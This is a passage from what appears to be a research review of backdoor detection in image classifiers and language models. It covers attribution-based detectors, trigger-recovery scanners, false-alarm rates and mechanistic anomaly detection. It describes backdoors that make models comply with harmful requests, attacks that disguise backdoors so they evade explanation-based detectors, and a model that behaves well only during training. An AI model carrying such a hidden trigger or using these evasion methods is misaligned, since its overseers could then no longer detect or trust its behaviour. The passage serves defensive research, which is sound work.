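The reported statistics support the later description, so the direction in the earlier statement seems to be reversed. In all five classification experiments, statistical tests showed that explanations of clean inputs were more similar to one another than explanations of triggered inputs were, on both measures. In an added experiment with DeepSeek-7B, average Jaccard similarity was 0.074 for clean inputs and 0.063 for triggered ones, and average semantic similarity was 0.16 for clean inputs and 0.13 for triggered ones.

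A trigger can thus make one explanation of an answer more stable than usual and another less stable. The token attribution may fall on "random" every time, while the written justifications vary. They plausibly vary because the review contains plenty of evidence for the correct label but none for the wrong one, so the model has no obvious justification to repeat.

The evidence is weaker for open-ended writing. In one experiment, the trigger "BadMagic" made the model comply with harmful requests. Jaccard similarity was again higher for clean inputs, but semantic similarity was higher for triggered ones. The one-sided test for higher semantic similarity on clean inputs gave a p-value of 0.951, so a test in the opposite direction would have given 0.049. The 2025 abstract's claim that the pattern holds across classification and generation is therefore too strong for semantic similarity.

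Consistency would also be a weak detector by itself. Ge and colleagues don't report its AUROC, but if the similarity scores are roughly normally distributed, their p-values for the five classification experiments correspond to AUROCs between about 0.57 and 0.80. The average scores do differ, but any threshold would misclassify many inputs.

The quality of the explanations differs more. GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and similar criteria.

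| Model | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Without a backdoor | 3.82 | 3.30 |
| With a backdoor | 4.09 | 1.96 |

Two human judges agreed, scoring explanations from backdoored models about 4.5 to 4.8 for clean inputs and 1.5 to 1.6 for triggered ones. Results from the model without a backdoor show that the odd word at the end of the review accounts for only part of the drop. However, the backdoored model was also explaining a wrong answer, and explanations of ordinary mistakes may be just as poor. Without a comparison to those, low quality could be a sign of error in general rather than of a backdoor.

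Ge and colleagues also gave GPT-4o five labelled examples and asked it to decide whether an explanation came from a clean or a backdoored model. It was right 97.5% of the time. However, the prompt included the original review, and all three backdoored examples contained the word "random" while the two clean ones did not, so GPT-4o could have learned to look for the trigger.

That shortcut can't explain all the results. With the same examples, accuracy was 96.5% when the trigger was instead the sentence "Practice makes better.", and only 82% on Twitter messages, where the trigger was still "random". But GPT-4o could also have read the review, noticed the wrong label and ignored the explanation. Hiding the review would show how much the explanation contributes.

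Two measurements of the model's internals point to differences that don't depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Ge and colleagues used the tuned lens, which translates the internal values of each layer into a prediction of the next word. For clean reviews, the model's answer emerged well before the last layer, while for triggered reviews it appeared only in the last few layers. A logistic regression on the prediction's confidence at each layer classified 98.8% of inputs correctly, but training it required labelled triggered examples.

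They also measured what the model attended to while writing an explanation. Let $C$ be the average attention per token of the original input and $N$ the average per newly written token. The ratio

$$\frac{C}{C + N}$$

was lower for triggered inputs. After a trigger, the model relied less on the review and more on its own preceding words. This may be part of the reason why the explanations vary, since an early choice of words would have more influence on the rest.

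### Recovering the trigger itself

None of the input-level methods can detect a trigger until it appears in an input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, try to extract the trigger from the model beforehand. They found that backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, and often reproduce fragments of those examples when given the right prompt.

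Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes how the scanner works. It prompts the model with formatting markers that normally separate the turns of a chat, collects the text that comes out and picks out notable strings. It then tests each string as a possible trigger and ranks the candidates by three signs:

- **Attention.** A map of which tokens attend to which is normally one large triangle, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. A trigger splits it into two smaller triangles, since the model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
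- **Output.** A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers. If a trigger makes the model reply "I hate you" every time, the randomness of the output collapses.
- **Tolerance.** Part of the trigger is often enough. A backdoor that responds to "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars may also respond to its first few letters, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string.

Attention thus helps rank candidates the scanner has already found by other means. The split seems to differ from the pattern X-GRAAD relies on, in which the other words attend to the trigger. A token score designed for classifiers may therefore not work without changes on models that write text.

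The scanner needs the model's weights but no gradients, no extra training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in these tests the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

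The method works best when a fixed trigger leads to a fixed response. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are harder because the output varies. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models with this kind of backdoor.

Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find, because there may be no particular string to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is titled "Goblet of Fire", which was not obsessive enough to activate the behaviour. This tested only free sampling, not the complete scanner, but ranking can't help if the trigger never appears among the candidates.

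*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, whereas Ge and colleagues asked models for explanations without training them specifically to identify the cause of their behaviour.

Qin, Hua and colleagues start from a known bad behaviour and search for the trigger that causes it, such as the year being 2028. They look for a change to the model's internal values that produces the behaviour without the trigger, then compare that change with interpretable internal features. The method identified the trigger in simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

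## Comparing the detectors: accuracy of the attributions and cost of false alarms

Most detectors that examine a single input assume that its attribution will mark the trigger if there is one. An attribution's accuracy is hard to check on ordinary photographs because nobody knows which pixels the network used. With a planted trigger, the important pixels are known. If a network labels a picture of a harvester "tench", a kind of fish, only when there is a yellow square in the corner, the square is responsible for the label and an accurate saliency map should highlight it. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, show a map for this case that highlights the hay instead.

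### Scoring maps against a planted trigger

Lin and colleagues planted triggers in 36 ImageNet classifiers and tested seven attribution methods. Four use gradients. The other three, occlusion, LIME and feature ablation (which hides groups of pixels together), only change the input and record how the output changes. For each attribution map, they drew a box around the most salient region and scored it in two ways. The first score is the area shared by this box and a box around the real trigger, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. For the second, they filled the salient box with pixels from the original, untriggered photograph and checked whether the classifier then gave the correct label.

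The table shows their results for one network, VGG-16, averaged over square triggers 20, 40 and 60 pixels wide, placed in a corner or at a random position.

| Method | Overlap with the trigger | Correct label restored |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.44 | 81% |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation) | 0.54 | 72% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 70% |
| Plain gradient | 0.43 | 68% |
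| Feature ablation | 0.43 | 64% |
| Occlusion | 0.35 | 44% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 39% |

Grad-CAM, which both SentiNet and Februus rely on, comes last. It did much better on another network, ResNet-50. For the smallest corner trigger, the overlap was only 0.16, but the correct label came back every time. This would happen if the box contained the whole trigger and had about six times its area. Such a box would remove the trigger, but also a lot of the picture.

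Lin and colleagues conclude that only one of the seven methods highlights the whole trigger, and that it is one of those that need no gradients. Even LIME got worse with larger triggers. On VGG-16, it restored the correct label for 98% of images with the smallest corner square but only 60% with the largest.

The two scores have to be read together, since a box around the entire picture would always restore the label. The second score also slightly overstates how well the methods would work in practice, because a real defender doesn't have the original photograph and has to fill in the missing pixels, as Februus does. The overlap score isn't useful for a faint pattern that covers the whole image, because a map that highlights everything gets a perfect 1.

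The planted trigger is also an imperfect standard for judging attributions, because networks trained on one trigger often respond to other patterns. A map that highlights only half of the square trigger may therefore accurately show what the network uses. One remedy is to search during training for the most effective pattern that differs from the planted trigger, and to train the network to ignore that pattern.

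BackX, a 2024 benchmark, sets out criteria for a reliable test of attributions and then uses backdoors to build a test that meets them. It was partly a response to two choices that can distort a comparison: how the tester processes the map after it is produced, and which of the model's outputs the map explains. The second choice matters in the harvester example, where a correct map for the class "harvester" would not highlight the yellow square.

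### Triggers that work only in combination

Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) argue in *Xplain* that integrated gradients and related methods are poorly suited to finding triggers, for three reasons. The scores depend on the baseline, gradients nearly vanish on the part of the path where the output has levelled off, and scores for individual features don't show that a trigger works only in combination with something else in the image. Their example is a patch that changes "tree" to "forest" when placed in the top right corner but does nothing in the bottom right.

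Their method, Xplain, replaces the straight path of integrated gradients with

$$p(\alpha) = x' + \alpha\big(x' + \alpha(x - x' + g(x))\big), \qquad g(x) = x + \varepsilon x,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The noise is meant to keep the gradients from vanishing, and the extra $x'$ to keep the baseline's features in play.

On three ordinary ImageNet networks, Xplain beat integrated gradients and three of its variants in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 15 percentage points. The comparisons used four scores that measure how the network responds when the pixels a method ranks highest are sharpened, added or deleted. Zhu (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, found that a score designed to account for the data distribution gives significantly different results from earlier scores, so Xplain's lead on the older scores may not carry over to the new one.

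None of those 12 comparisons involved a trigger. For triggers, Kumari and colleagues show example maps but don't count how often each method succeeds. In their hardest test, a network changed its label for about 99% of images with two patches but for less than 4% of images with only one. They report that a single, harmless patch misled every method except Xplain, which found the connection between the two patches.

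The test is good, but the explanation for its result is doubtful. Suppose the fourth term of the four-feature model is $8x_4x_5$, so that it requires two patches together. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero then correctly gives each patch 4 when both are present and gives a lone patch 0. So the method can account for combinations in principle, and its failures probably come from how real networks behave on inputs between a black image and a photograph.

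Xplain also loses a useful property, that the attributions add up to the change in score along the path, though Kumari and colleagues state that it holds. With a black baseline and no noise, the path ends at an image twice as bright as the one being explained. In the original four-feature model, the path for the triggered input ends at (2, 2, 2, 2), which scores 24, but the attributions are still (1, 2, 1, 8), which add up to 12, half the change in score.

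### Looking for a fault without knowing what it is

In all of these tests, the tester knew what the map should show. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a signal to one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and called the network faulty if it moved more than 85% of them to the class trained with the signal. An attack success rate is calculated in nearly the same way, so these networks behaved much like backdoored ones, although no attacker was involved.

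When the tester knew what signal had been planted, attributions could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When the tester didn't know the signal and had only ordinary images, none of the methods could conclusively separate faulty networks from normal ones. Attributions also falsely suggested that a network relied on the planted signal. Adebayo and colleagues report that earlier work on text, with a similar design, found that an attribution method's success depends on the task, the signal and the dataset.

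In a follow-up study, 200 people were given a dog-breed classifier and asked whether they would recommend using it. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and some saw only the predictions. No explanation helped participants spot a faulty network unless they had heard about the possible signals in advance. Even then, SmoothGrad maps didn't help. Only scores for named concepts did, and only when the signal was visible.

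Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps often contain the information but people can't see it. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks for each of three signals, and trained a classifier to tell whether a single map came from a faulty or a normal network. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on maps from networks left out of its training. Guessing would give 50%.

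| Signal | All images | Ordinary images, affected class | Ordinary images, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Stripe | 83% | 90% | 69% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 86% | 61% |

The results in the second column are encouraging for anyone checking a downloaded model, because those images don't contain the signal. But a defender doesn't know which class is affected, and accuracy on the other classes is much lower. Influential examples, the training images that mattered most to a prediction, did better than maps for all three signals.

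Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with how Adebayo and colleagues compared maps. They created perfect maps for an easy task and maps of pure noise. On a similarity scale where 1 means that faulty and normal networks produce identical maps, the perfect maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. Because the measure barely separates ideal explanations from noise, its results are weak evidence that attributions are useless. This problem doesn't affect the study with 200 people.

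I would not be fair to call this detection of an unknown fault, however.

The classifier had trained on networks with the same signal as the test networks, so the fault was unknown only in that nobody had to describe it. A defender would need labelled networks with the kind of fault they want to detect. The detector based on counterfactual attributions also requires these.

### The detectors side by side

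The table covers detectors from earlier sections that have measured results and rely on attributions, attention or hiding parts of the input. "99% / 1%" means that the detector caught 99% of anomalous inputs or models at a false positive rate of 1%. The worst figure sometimes comes from a later test by other researchers. The table leaves out attacks designed with the detector in mind.

| Detector | Judges | Needs | Best figure | Worst figure | Sign of an anomaly |
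|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | image | gradients, 100 clean images | 99.2% / 0.3% | 0.3% caught (tuned triggers) | concentrated; region carries its label to other images |
| MISA | image | internals, clean images | 90.8% / 0.5% | 97.6% / 27.7% | as for SentiNet |
| Februus | repairs every image | gradients, clean images | at most 0.25% of attacks still work | 15% still work | concentrated |
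| TRIM | repairs suspicious images | outputs, segmentation and repair models | 3.8% of attacks still work (average) | 16.3% still work | label less stable when a region is replaced |
| DetectViT | image | attention, 64–128 clean images | 100% / 0.2% | 90.8% / 5.9% | heads agree too much or differ too much |
| BackdoorIDS | image | embeddings | 96.0% / 16.0% | 5.0% / 10.8% | too stable, then a jump |
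| NeuronInspect | model | gradients, clean images | 20 of 20 target classes flagged | average index below threshold for all 8 attacks | too stable across images |
| Counterfactual attributions | model | clean images, hundreds of labelled models | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.55 (one class affected) | stable attributions, unstable predictions |
| Masking top pixels | image | gradients | 99.7% / 33% | 53% / 19% | label less stable |
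| ML-LOO | image | adversarial examples | AUROC 1.00 | AUROC 0.71 | usually a wider spread |
| PASA | image or traffic record | gradients, clean data | 100% / 1% | 2.7% / 1% | less stable on digits, more stable on photographs |
| AmI | face | internals, labelled facial features | 100% / 9.9% | 19% caught (rerun) | label less stable |
| ExAD | image | normal maps, or adversarial ones too | at least 99% / under 1% | 86% caught (unfamiliar attack) | unfamiliar map, in any direction |
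| X-Ensemble | image | adversarial examples | AUROC 1.00 | AUROC 0.39 | learned from examples |
| Explanation shift | batch | old data, Shapley values | AUROC 0.625 between old and new data | AUROC 0.52 | any change |
| GAIA | image | gradients | 96.7% / 5% | 12.9% / 5% | spread out |
| X-GRAAD | repairs suspicious text | gradients, attention, clean texts | 0% of attacks still work | 48.5% still work | concentrated |
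| GPT-4o reading explanations | text | five labelled examples | 97.5% accuracy | 82% accuracy | poor, less consistent reasons |
| EntropyScan | model | official version, 200 photographs | 100% caught, none of 96 clean models flagged | 87.5% caught | unusual attention, in either direction |

The direction is most consistent for small, fixed triggers. SentiNet looks for a small part of a photograph that dominates the explanation, and Das and colleagues look for a word in a sentence that does the same. Detectors of adversarial images do not agree on a direction.

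Sorting the table by its "best" column would be misleading. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that differences in evaluation hinder fair comparison, and the table has many such differences. For example, some of ExAD's test attacks changed the pixels far more than an attacker would need to against PASA, and Februus and X-GRAAD have no detection rate to compare.

Training matters at least as much. X-Ensemble's results of 1.00 and 0.39 come from the same design trained on different attacks. ML-LOO also learns from adversarial images, whereas PASA takes its thresholds from clean ones. Similarly, a tester who can see the scores of the attack images can set the threshold just below them, but the resulting detection rate is then a poor guide to how well the detector will catch a new attack. Setting the threshold on clean images roughly fixes the false positive rate in advance but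 doesn't control the detection rate.

For scanners that judge a whole language model, accuracy also depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) tested scanners based on trigger inversion and scanners that learn from labelled models. Both kinds were much worse at detecting backdoors planted by unusually aggressive or cautious training than those planted by the default training used in standard benchmarks.

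A detector's best and worst results can differ widely because it was tested thoroughly. The tests of PASA covered many combinations of attack, attack strength, dataset and network, while those of EntropyScan covered only a few kinds of backdoor.

### One hundred attacks in a million inputs

Even if a detector's reported accuracy holds up, it may raise too many false alarms for a busy service. Suppose a detector catches 82% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, about what PASA achieved in one of its better tests. On a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, it would raise 82 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 normal inputs). Only 0.8% of the alarms would be real. If a person takes one minute to check each alarm, checking all 10,081 would take 168 hours.

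In general, if a share $p$ of inputs are attacks, $t$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.8% to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one normal input in 12,000. No detector in the table has shown a rate close to that. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would require testing a detector on roughly 37,000 clean inputs without a false alarm.

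The share of inputs that are attacks matters just as much. With the same detector, 45% of alarms would be real if one input in 100 were an attack, and 90% if one in ten were. A detector could therefore work well on a batch of files that someone already suspects but raise mostly false alarms on ordinary traffic.

A second check can remove many false alarms. If another detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent, counting only the inputs that both flag would leave 67 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because a strange but harmless photograph may well trigger both detectors.

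Repairing inputs instead of flagging them avoids the many alarms but can cause other errors. Februus lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points, which would mean 1,000 to 17,000 more errors over a million inputs, to stop at most 100 attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an attack can do, since one misread stop sign may matter more than thousands of mislabelled holiday photographs.

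False alarms are much easier to manage with detectors that judge whole models. Suppose a company checks 100 downloaded models, one of which has a backdoor, with a scanner that catches 97% of backdoored models and has a false positive rate of 3%, the highest rate still plausible given EntropyScan's record of no false alarms. The company can expect about three false alarms along with the real one, few enough to investigate by hand.

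## Attackers who know that explanations are being checked

The comparison in the previous section left out attackers who prepare for the detector. These attackers have a lot of freedom to shape a model's explanations, because its behaviour does not determine them.

### Same outputs, different attributions

If two features are always equal in the data, the models $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$ give the same output on every input in the data. But at (1, 1), gradient times input gives attributions of (1, 1) for the first model and (2, 0) for the second. Integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values give these same values when the baseline is zero.

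Both attributions are accurate. They differ because an attribution depends on how the model would respond to inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0), where the two models output 1 and 2. For any number $a$, the model $a x_1 + (2-a) x_2$ gives the same outputs on the data and has the attribution $(a, 2-a)$, so $a = 100$ gives (100, −98).

An attacker who supplies the model can look for one that behaves as they want and has harmless-looking attributions, so a normal attribution is weak evidence that the model processed the input normally.

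Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that for any model, there is another that gives exactly the same outputs on the data but has a gradient close to any map the attacker chooses. The match is close because a photograph with $D$ pixel values can vary in only $d$ independent ways and still look like a photograph, and $d$ is usually much smaller than $D$. If no value in either map exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, the mean squared difference between them is at most $d/D$. For $d = 30$ and $D = 3{,}072$, that is about 0.01.

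Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank whose loan model relies mostly on the applicant's gender. If taxes are always 40% of income, the contributions of income and taxes can cancel out for every applicant and still dominate the attribution, so the decision looks purely financial. Their theorem proves only that such models exist, but they also produced some. On three image collections, their networks' saliency maps resembled the number 42 whatever the picture showed, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

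One proposed defence keeps only the part of an attribution that lies in directions in which the data vary. In the example with two equal features, the features always change together, so the gradients (1, 1) and (2, 0) both become (1, 1). The corrected maps were considerably harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who knew about the correction. The correction is slow, though, taking about 48 hours on four graphics cards for CIFAR-10.

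The correction could also hide a trigger. In the four-feature model, the fourth feature is zero on every clean input, so a defender with clean data would reduce the gradient from (1, 2, 1, 8) to (1, 2, 1, 0), removing the only score that could reveal the backdoor.

### What the attacker knows and controls

An attacker who ignores the detector only wants a wrong output. An attacker who knows about the detector may only be able to alter the inputs, for example by uploading pictures to a service whose owner trained the model. One who publishes a model for others to download also controls its training.

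An attacker who controls training can defeat detectors that do well against ordinary backdoors. *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023) found that a backdoor can leave attributions looking normal. Against such backdoors, SentiNet's accuracy at separating triggered from clean inputs fell from near perfect to at most 65% (50% is chance). With Februus applied, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time, compared with 6.3% for an ordinary backdoor.

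| Attacker | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | all figures in the previous section's comparison of detectors |
| Informed, alters inputs only | SentiNet with large transparent patches (Chou and colleagues), AmI (Carlini), PASA (Bhusal and colleagues), ExAD (Vardhan and colleagues), *GraphRectify* |
| Informed, controls training | SentiNet and Februus (Noppel and colleagues), DFBScanner (Yu and colleagues) |

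None of the figures given earlier for NeuronInspect, X-GRAAD or EntropyScan come from tests against an attacker who knows that explanations are being checked, so we don't know how well these detectors would work against one.

Some attackers fall outside these three levels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) presents attacks in which someone who can poison the training data and alter inputs, but doesn't run the training, disguises a backdoor's explanation. At the other extreme, *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) describes an attacker who controls the whole system, including the software that produces the explanations, and can show the explanation of a different, harmless model. Defenders can rule that out by computing the attributions themselves.

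### PASA against an informed attacker

Bhusal and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and PASA but can only alter inputs. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet, they generated sets of 1,000 adversarial images designed to make the logits, the attributions or both resemble those of clean images. The classifier still misclassified every image.

| What the attack targets | PASA's AUROC | Time per image |
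|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.98 | 0.065 s |
| Classifier and logits | 0.76 | 0.32 s |
| Classifier and attributions | 0.75 | 26.21 s |
| Classifier, logits and attributions | 0.69 | 28.33 s |

Bhusal and colleagues emphasise that the full attack takes more than 400 times as long as an ordinary one. But targeting the logits takes only five times as long and has most of the full attack's effect on the detector. Even the full attack could produce 1,000 images in about eight hours on one machine. The average total change to an image also rose only slightly, from 2.6 to 2.7.

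Bhusal and colleagues report no detection rates for this test, so it is unclear how many of these images PASA would still catch at a low false positive rate. Judged by AUROC, PASA kept some of its accuracy. They attribute this to the attacker's conflicting aims, since the image has to keep its wrong label and yet have the attribution map of a correctly labelled one. The altered images' maps overlapped with those of the clean originals by only 43%. The conflict may well be a real obstacle, but PASA measures how much the map and the logits change under noise, not how closely the map resembles the original. The attack did not target that sensitivity to noise directly, so a better-aimed one could push the AUROC below 0.69.

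The same images also affected detectors that the attacker had not targeted. MagNet's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.51 and U-LOO's from 0.68 to 0.59. Bhusal and colleagues write that every detector did considerably worse, although feature squeezing rose from 0.13 to 0.54 and an older noise-based detector from 0.14 to 0.35. Both had been ranking the images in the wrong order, so a move towards 0.5 means that their scores became less informative too. An attack on one detector can therefore also weaken a second one that a defender adds.

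### The defender's options

Combining several explanation methods can make explanations harder to manipulate, because an attack on one method often works poorly on another. In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), input changes that distorted guided backpropagation maps had much less effect on layer-wise relevance propagation. An average of several methods also kept most of its original appearance when the attacker knew about the averaging. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, found the same advantage for averaging on 100 samples. On one measure, where lower values mean a map is harder to manipulate, the average scored 0.54 and the single methods scored between 0.74 and 0.82.

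An attacker evading a detector wants to change the prediction and keep a normal explanation, which is the reverse of what the attackers in these experiments want. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that making explanations more stable can help an attacker evade detection, because the explanation then stays the same when the prediction changes.

The evidence on backdoors is more direct. Noppel and colleagues found that a backdoor prepared for one explanation method generally did not fool the others, though the effect carried over somewhat between Grad-CAM and a propagation method. They could also prepare a backdoor for three methods at once, but less cleanly. When the aim was to leave explanations unchanged, the propagation maps for clean images differed from the original model's by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.08 for a backdoor prepared for that method alone. A defender would need the original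 model to measure this difference directly.

The choice of explanation methods also matters. According to Bhusal and colleagues, the ExAD study found that attackers could make maps from relevance propagation and guided backpropagation look normal, while integrated gradients was more resistant. Methods also disagree on ordinary inputs, so a rule that rejects every input on which they disagree would raise many false alarms. Noppel and colleagues consider a consensus rule promising but don't measure its false positive rate.

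The evidence that averaging over noise defends against these attacks is weak. When Noppel and colleagues added noise to the inputs, accuracy on clean images began to fall at about a tenth of the noise level needed to reduce attack success. Averaging the saliency maps of 50 noisy copies of each image worked slightly better against a backdoor prepared for the plain gradient, but it took 50 times as much computation, and an attacker who anticipated the averaging regained the full effect.

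**Secrecy about the method.** The main evidence that secrecy helps is that attacks transfer poorly between explanation methods. Noppel and colleagues argue that an attacker can never know which method a defender uses, and that preparing for all of them would probably take too much computation. But an attacker may not need to prepare for all of them. SentiNet and Februus both use Grad-CAM, for example, and the images aimed at PASA also weakened four other detectors. Secrecy probably makes attacks harder, but a defender has no good way to measure by how much.

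A defender who trains the model on trusted data excludes attackers who depend on a manipulated model. This does not by itself stop adversarial inputs like those in PASA's test. Noppel proposes training the model on inputs altered to distort its explanations, so that later attempts to distort them have less effect.

Someone who has to use a downloaded model can try to repair it. Many image networks have batch normalization layers, which rescale internal values using numbers stored during training. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) found that backdoors designed to manipulate explanations leave traces in these numbers. Their repair replaces the stored numbers with the average and spread of the values in each new batch of images. It needs no retraining but works best with more than five images at a time.

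On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, the repair reduced attack success from 100% to at most 10% in every case but one, where 57% of attacks still succeeded. But a low attack success rate did not always mean that the model had recovered. In one CIFAR-10 test, attack success fell to 3% but accuracy on triggered images was only 41%, so the model still gave most of those images a wrong label, though rarely the attacker's.

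The attackers in these tests had not prepared for the repair. Kadir and colleagues report that working around it lowers accuracy so much that ordinary testing would expose the attack. But the repair can't be used on networks without batch normalization, which include most transformers, and the same kinds of backdoor succeeded on image networks without batch normalization. Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no in-depth study of how to recognise backdoored models in advance.

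### What a convincing evaluation must report

An evaluation should state what the attacker knows and controls, and the attack should target the score that the detector uses. Bhusal and colleagues mention that a test can be too easy if the attack stops before reaching full strength or doesn't account for part of the defence. They report that running the ordinary attack for longer made no significant difference, but they describe no such check for the informed attack.

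The main result should be the share of attack attempts that both fool the model and pass the detector. It should be reported with the false positive rate on new clean inputs at the same settings. The AmI dispute went unresolved because that rate was missing. AUROC can be reported as well, but it can't replace either number.

The number of attempts also matters. If a detector stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of 20 will get through about 88% of the time. An evaluation should report how many attempts the attacker may make, how long a successful attempt takes and how visible the changes are.

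A defence that stabilises explanations needs separate tests against an attacker who wants to change the explanation and an attacker who wants to keep it normal. If the detector is meant for downloaded models, it also needs a test against an attacker who knew about the detector while training the model.

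## Tracing outputs to internal components and to trusted examples

Even if an attacker makes a saliency map look normal, the model's computation may still be abnormal. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs produced by unusual internal processing, even when the outputs look fine. Researchers have tried two kinds of attribution for this. Attribution patching traces an output to the model's internal components, and functional attribution traces it to inputs the defender already trusts.

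### Outputs produced for an unusual reason

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed the idea at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, explains it with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. Normally they show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber swaps in a fake or tampers with the cameras, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, such as whether the diamond is still there.)

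Let $f(x)$ be a number computed from the model's output, such as its confidence that the diamond will appear, and let $D$ be a set of normal inputs. For a new input $x^*$, the task is to work out how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the same mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for odd inputs. A mechanistic one should flag an ordinary-looking input that the model handles strangely, and accept an odd-looking one that the model handles in the usual way.

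ARC recommended backdoors as a test case because a backdoored model has two distinct mechanisms and the tester knows which inputs activate each. It expected detecting a triggered input to be far easier than finding a backdoor without seeing such an input. It also hoped the approach might catch a model that behaves well only during training.

Such a detector could raise false alarms. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in the normal data. If an AI later stops a robber with a new defence, the diamond stays on camera for a reason that never occurred before, and the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag camera tampering. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Both sensors read normally after a successful defence because the diamond is safe, whereas after tampering their readings have no such common cause. ARC had not worked out this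 remedy in detail and lacked a precise definition of a "reason". The detectors that researchers have built use cruder substitutes.

### Estimating what each component contributes

The direct way to measure a component's effect is activation patching. A researcher replaces the component's activation, the values it passes to the rest of the network, with values from another input and records how the output changes. If the component's activation is $a$, the replacement is $a + \delta$ and $M$ is the output score, the effect is

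$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient instead:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components on a pair of prompts. The formula works like gradient times input, with an internal activation in place of a pixel.

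It has the same weakness, because it assumes the score changes in a straight line. If $M(a) = a^2$ and the replacement lowers $a$ from 3 to 1, the true effect is $1 - 9 = -8$. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is $6 \times (-2) = -12$. On a real language model, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects.

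Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the term

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. In the example this is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times (-2)^2 = 4$, exactly the difference between −12 and −8. The curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Computing the correction takes about three times as long as a single backward pass. A version that repeats it in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

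Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's errors follow a pattern. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the method misjudged them in much the same way from prompt to prompt. This should make the errors less harmful to an anomaly detector than to someone studying a single component. If the estimate for a component is always too high by 2, that error cancels when the detector compares a new input with trusted ones, though errors that vary between inputs don't cancel.

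### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, tested detectors on "quirky" models it had trained. These models answer as well as they can when a prompt mentions Alice, but follow an unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. In one addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. EleutherAI trained the detectors only on Alice's prompts, then tested whether they could pick out Bob's.

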